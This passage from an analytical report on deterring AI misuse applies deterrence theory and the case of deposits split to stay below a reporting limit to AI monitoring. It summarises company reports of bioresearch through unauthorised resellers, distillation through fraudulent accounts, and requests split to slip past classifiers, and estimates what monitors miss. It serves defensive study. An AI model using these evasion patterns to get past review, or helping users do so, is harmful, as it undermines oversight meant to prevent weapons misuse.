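This is the deterrence threshold from the inspection games, with retaliation after a success subtracted from the attacker's gain.

*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) reproduces the original estimates, which put *v* at $3 trillion and *a* at up to $1 billion. Retaliation costs the group $2.98 trillion after a success and either nothing or $50 billion after a failure. The table applies the formula to a single bomb with *a* = $1 billion and assumes that a check finds 80% of bombs.

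| Retaliation the group expects | P needed | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | Even all of them would not be enough |
| Only after a failure | 98.3% | Even all of them would not be enough |
| Only after a success | 95% | Even all of them would not be enough |
| After either | 27% | 34% |

Haphuriwat and colleagues conclude that the United States may need to inspect only some containers if it can credibly threaten costly retaliation, but will probably need to inspect every container otherwise. They estimate 12 million containers and $30 per inspection, so inspecting 34% would cost about $122 million and inspecting all of them would cost $360 million. Both sums are tiny compared with the damage from one bomb, so the case for partial inspection can't rest on inspection costs alone.

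The 34% inspection rate in the last row depends on a threat of retaliation that removes more than 99% of the group's gain even when the attack succeeds. If retaliation after a success cost the group $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, inspectors would have to check more than 80% of containers. The conclusion that deterrence depends on retaliation is much more reliable than any particular inspection rate.

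Shan and Zhuang also consider whether the group believes the threat. The United States loses something by retaliating too, so the threat is credible only if that loss is smaller than the reputational loss from backing down plus any public reward for following through. They suggest retaliating against a state that supplied the weapon, which could make states less willing to help terrorists. An adversary who collects answers from a chatbot may have no such sponsor. The closest equivalent to retaliation is arrest, which requires the company or the police to identify the person.

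The adversary has one disadvantage compared with the smuggler, because a campaign of 200 queries gives reviewers 200 chances to catch it, while a bomb passes through the port only once. At the base-case recognition probability, a P of 27% requires a review rate of only about 0.3%. The disadvantage disappears if the adversary needs only one answer, or if discovery closes only one account.

The smuggler can also send several bombs, and in the model the attack fails only if inspectors find all of them. If inspectors checked every container and had an 80% chance of finding each bomb, they would stop a five-bomb attack only 33% of the time. An adversary who repeats a campaign from several unconnected accounts has the same advantage, because only one attempt needs to succeed.

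Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that some groups may ignore the severity of retaliation, or may want to look impossible to deter so that governments stop trying. They argue that denial can still deter people who are willing to die. The model allows for this, but the group has so much to gain from success that it must be almost sure of failure before it gives up.

### Deposits kept below a reporting limit

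American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and must combine the transactions they know one person made in a day. A customer can avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits on different days. This rule is nearly the opposite of the splitting-proof review rule, because the chance of a report jumps from zero to 100% once the daily total passes $10,000.

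American courts at first disagreed about whether customers who split deposits to stay below the reporting limit were breaking the law. The duty to report fell on the bank, which had nothing to report if every deposit was below the limit. Congress settled the question in 1986 by making the splitting itself a crime. The offence, known as structuring, is dividing transactions to avoid a report, and it applies even if the money is legal.

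Prosecutors then had to prove the customer's knowledge and intent. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid part of a casino debt with cheques bought from several banks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the customer meant to avoid the report.

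The case of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, shows how quickly a person can adapt to scrutiny. He withdrew $50,000 in cash 15 times to pay for another man's silence about past misconduct. After bank staff asked about the withdrawals, he began taking out less than $10,000 at a time, which avoided automatic reports. According to the 2015 indictment, he made at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totaling about $952,000, or just under $9,000 each. Their pattern became the evidence against him, and he pleaded guilty to structuring.

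Such cases can't show how common splitting is, because they include only people whom banks or investigators noticed. Banks do not publish their customers' deposits, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how many fall just below $10,000. Better data exist for a threshold in Spain, where the tax authority monitors companies more closely once their yearly revenue passes €6 million. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that an unusually large number of companies reported revenue just below that figure.

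Most of these people and companies wanted to avoid scrutiny or tax, and none was trying to cause mass harm, but a patient adversary would use the same method. If a business owner will rearrange deposits to avoid a form, an AI company should expect someone with far more at stake to divide a campaign to avoid any fixed threshold they know about.

Punishing people for structuring, or splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting, also penalizes people who earned their money legally. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations in which the tax service had seized money. Where the source of the money was clear, it was legal in about nine cases out of ten, and many of the owners ran ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. The tax service had already announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing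 legally earned money in these cases, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

An AI company could similarly ban users from splitting up a dangerous request to avoid its safeguards. It could then act on a pattern of split requests without proving what the user planned to do with the answers. But students and researchers also break large problems into small questions, and a rule that applied regardless of motive would catch many of them.

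### Certainty and severity of punishment

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) finds much stronger evidence that offenders are deterred by the chance of being caught than by the size of the punishment. More police, used in ways that make arrest seem likely, can reduce crime. The paper finds little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews later work and reaches a similar view.

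One reason is that people care less about punishments far in the future. Suppose an offender discounts each later year by 10%. Doubling a sentence from ten years to 20 then makes it only 39% worse to the offender, because the extra years are a decade away. But doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected punishment. An AI company can't control sentences, but it can raise P and make referral to the police more likely.

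Making punishment certain does not always deter people. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation a short, prompt spell in jail for each violation, and an early trial reported large falls in drug use and arrests. A later experiment with more than 1,500 people in four other states found no clear reduction in re-arrests. Many participants had addictions, which may limit how much any threat can change their behaviour.

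The general finding comes mostly from ordinary crime, much of it impulsive, and may apply less well to people who plan for months. Someone who discounts the future by only 3% a year would find a 20-year sentence 74% worse than a ten-year one. Severity could therefore matter more to a patient adversary than to a typical burglar, if the adversary fears prison at all. Nagin also separates the chance of arrest from the chance of punishment after an arrest, and considers the first the better deterrent. A ban is a much weaker penalty than an arrest for an adversary with several unlinked accounts.

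## What AI companies have reported about misuse campaigns they caught

AI companies usually punish misuse with a ban, and several have described what happened before and after the bans they imposed. Their reports cover only the cases they caught and chose to publish, so the reports are better evidence of how detection works than of how often it succeeds.

### Five biology cases

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biology cases involve unnamed working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm". All five involved people who had bypassed Anthropic's limits on where Claude may be used.

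In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that might help it spread or escape immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

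Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities, and Claude was giving editorial help with papers from the chikungunya research. This is a rare real-world measurement of how long a ban delays an operator, and it is close to the five days assumed in the delay model, where one ban lengthened the base-case campaign by about 7%. A lone adversary might take longer to return, because this operator ran a business that depended on replacing accounts.

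In the second case, a researcher studying how avian influenza adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only models from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical, with data analysis and study design.

If 2,000 of those messages had been recognisable, reviewers at the base-case values of r and s would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing them all, and would typically have noticed the researcher within the first few hundred. Either r and s were much lower for this traffic, or few of the messages looked suspicious on their own.

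In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the proposal aimed to weaken a virus. Human review after the responses were released could hardly have interrupted an hour's work. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so a reviewer who opened the account would have found this customer's requests mixed with other customers'.

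The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed this work because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, a violation it could establish without proving their intent.

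Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company wants to restrict its most advanced biological capabilities to vetted users and keep enough data to investigate misuse afterwards. Human reviewers have much the same difficulty. Anthropic's investigators had far more context than a reviewer reading a single query, and they still did not claim to know what these scientists intended. A reviewer may therefore see that an account deserves investigation long before anyone can justify calling its activity a harmful campaign.

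Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The search started from institutions that already concerned the company, so the result doesn't show how common such work is among all users.

### Campaigns to copy a model

The largest campaigns on record try to copy the AI itself. Developers call this distillation, and it is legitimate when the model's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which made more than 16 million exchanges in total, or about 670 per account.

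Investigators connected the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, synchronised timing and details of the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the five for which it published totals.

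| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

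At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Catching some part of a campaign this size is easy. If reviewers read one query in a million and recognised half of the campaign's queries that they read, they would expect to recognise about 75 of Alibaba's 151 million. A base-case campaign of 200 queries is 755,000 times smaller, so Anthropic's success against Alibaba is no evidence that it would notice a campaign that small. The ease of replacing accounts is more relevant to small campaigns, because an individual can buy access from a reseller, as the customer with the orthopoxvirus proposal did.

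Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, which corresponds to raising the linkage probability, l, in the detection model. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

Zhipu's campaign shows deterrence by denial. The company first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The avian influenza researcher also ended up using weaker models. In both cases the safeguards protected the best model, but the adversary continued with other models.

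### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI and Google publish similar case studies, with fewer numbers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts, probably run from China, but doesn't give the size of either.

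Some investigations begin with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp started the inquiry into a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. Other companies have a chance to notice scams and propaganda because these have to reach the public, whereas someone learning to make a weapon can keep the AI's answers private.

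The most relevant OpenAI figure comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of queries from the summer of 2025, summarised by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Experts who later read the exchanges judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. The law did not require OpenAI to report these users, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

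So most of those users probably lost only their accounts. Some may just have been curious, and a police visit would have been harsh for them. But an adversary who read the coverage would learn that asking such questions doesn't usually lead to a police visit, and would expect to lose less if caught.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI promised automated review of blocked biological answers and human review "when needed". Enforcement also depends partly on other businesses. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may block an individual user of a customer's product for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it tells the customer to keep that person from opening a new account.

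Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign to copy an AI model, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the model's detailed reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected that reasoning. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets of several state-backed hacking groups, but does not say how many. One Chinese group had used Gemini, Google's AI model, several days a week to do research and fix its own code.

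Google says it could act more widely against the hacking groups because of their "operational security failures", meaning mistakes in hiding their activity. A group that made no such mistakes might never have appeared in the report.

### Banned accounts in bulk

Larger data sets depend less on a few striking stories, but they have their own selection problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some and investigators found others. The study excludes other banned accounts because Anthropic knew too little about their activities to classify them, so it probably under-represents users who revealed little before the ban.

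The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that the number of attack techniques an account used did not distinguish the most dangerous users. The typical account used 16. A state-sponsored espionage group with the highest possible risk score used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, so a monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would not have singled the group out. The group stood out because it had an AI agent carry out a long chain of steps with little human help.

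Anthropic's September report includes a case that resembles the laboratory tests on divided tasks. Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker broke the work into smaller pieces.

Total bans are much higher. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported in the January edition for the previous six months. Neither total separates dangerous misuse from other violations. Anthropic can also ban accounts for being opened from an unsupported location (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*), so a crackdown on resellers could raise the total by millions even if the number of people seeking weapons stayed the same.

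The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably above 0.4%, because some innocent users never appeal, and below 11%, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. Fraudulent accounts that resellers create in bulk lower the overall rate, so the rate among real biologists could be much higher.

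### What the reports leave out

Suppose half of adversaries are careless and half are careful, and a company catches 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Nine in ten of the adversaries it catches will then be careless. If it improves its monitors by studying those cases, it may get better at catching the kind of adversary it already catches. Companies also publish only some of what they find. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and an instalment of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* calls its selection "a limited snapshot".

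None of these companies gives a review rate or a detection probability, so readers can't estimate the total number of campaigns from the number caught. Ten caught campaigns could mean about 16 attempts if the detection probability is 63%, or 100 if it is 10%.

Deterrence is even harder to see. A company would catch fewer campaigns if news of bans persuaded half of all would-be adversaries not to try, but also if the same number tried and hid their purpose better. To tell these apart, the company needs evidence about the people it does not catch, and those who never tried leave no queries to study.

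AI companies cannot see misuse of models that people run on their own machines. Anthropic banned a consultant who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it. OpenAI notes that China's covert influence strategy emphasises Chinese models that operators run locally. If stricter review moved adversaries to such models, the misuse a company detects would fall even if total harm stayed the same.

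### Estimating what monitors miss

A company can measure one of these gaps, the misuse that its software fails to flag, by having people read a random sample of unflagged messages. If a share p of those messages is harmful, the chance that N random ones include no harmful message is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If reviewers would recognise any harmful message, and find none among N, the company can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/N. When they recognise only a fraction s of harmful messages, the limit rises to 3/(sN).

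In the earlier staffing example, 52 reviewers read 25,000 unflagged messages a day, or 750,000 in a month. If they found nothing harmful in that month, and s was 50%, the harmful share would be below eight in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, there could still be up to 20,000 harmful messages daily, enough for more than 6,000 simultaneous campaigns at three queries a day each. If the reviewers found nothing for a full year, the limit would fall to about 1,600 messages a day, or roughly 550 campaigns. Such an audit could reveal a badly broken classifier, but it could not show that dangerous campaigns are rare.

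Sampling a smaller and riskier group gives a much better estimate. Each day in the staffing example, reviewers also read 17,300 of the 2,475,000 messages that the first classifier flags and the second monitor clears. If they found nothing harmful in a month, they could estimate that this group contains at most about 29 harmful messages a day.

If the reviewers find harmful messages, they can estimate the total by dividing the number they find by the review rate and by s. At the error rates assumed earlier, they would find about 24 in a month, which implies about 230 harmful messages a day, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 340. The estimate excludes messages the first classifier never flagged.

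All these limits depend on s, which is probably lower for unflagged messages than for flagged ones, since whatever hides a message's purpose from software may also hide it from a person. If s is 5% instead of 50%, the limit from the month-long audit of unflagged traffic rises to 200,000 harmful messages a day. Test cases could measure s for unflagged messages too, but only for the kinds of disguise that the company's staff thought to include.

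Reviewers could instead read whole accounts for more context. If they read 3,000 random accounts and found none harmful, the harmful share would be below about one in 1,000, assuming they would recognise any harmful account. A service with a billion accounts could still have about a million harmful ones. Reviewers may also miss a campaign even when they read a whole account. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

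A company could also use outside tips to estimate what share of campaigns its monitors catch. It would take the campaigns reported to it by other companies or the police and count how many its monitors had already flagged. If they had flagged 12 out of 20, they would appear to catch about 60% of campaigns of that kind. The method suits scams, because victims and social media companies report them, but few outsiders could report somebody privately collecting answers about a pathogen.
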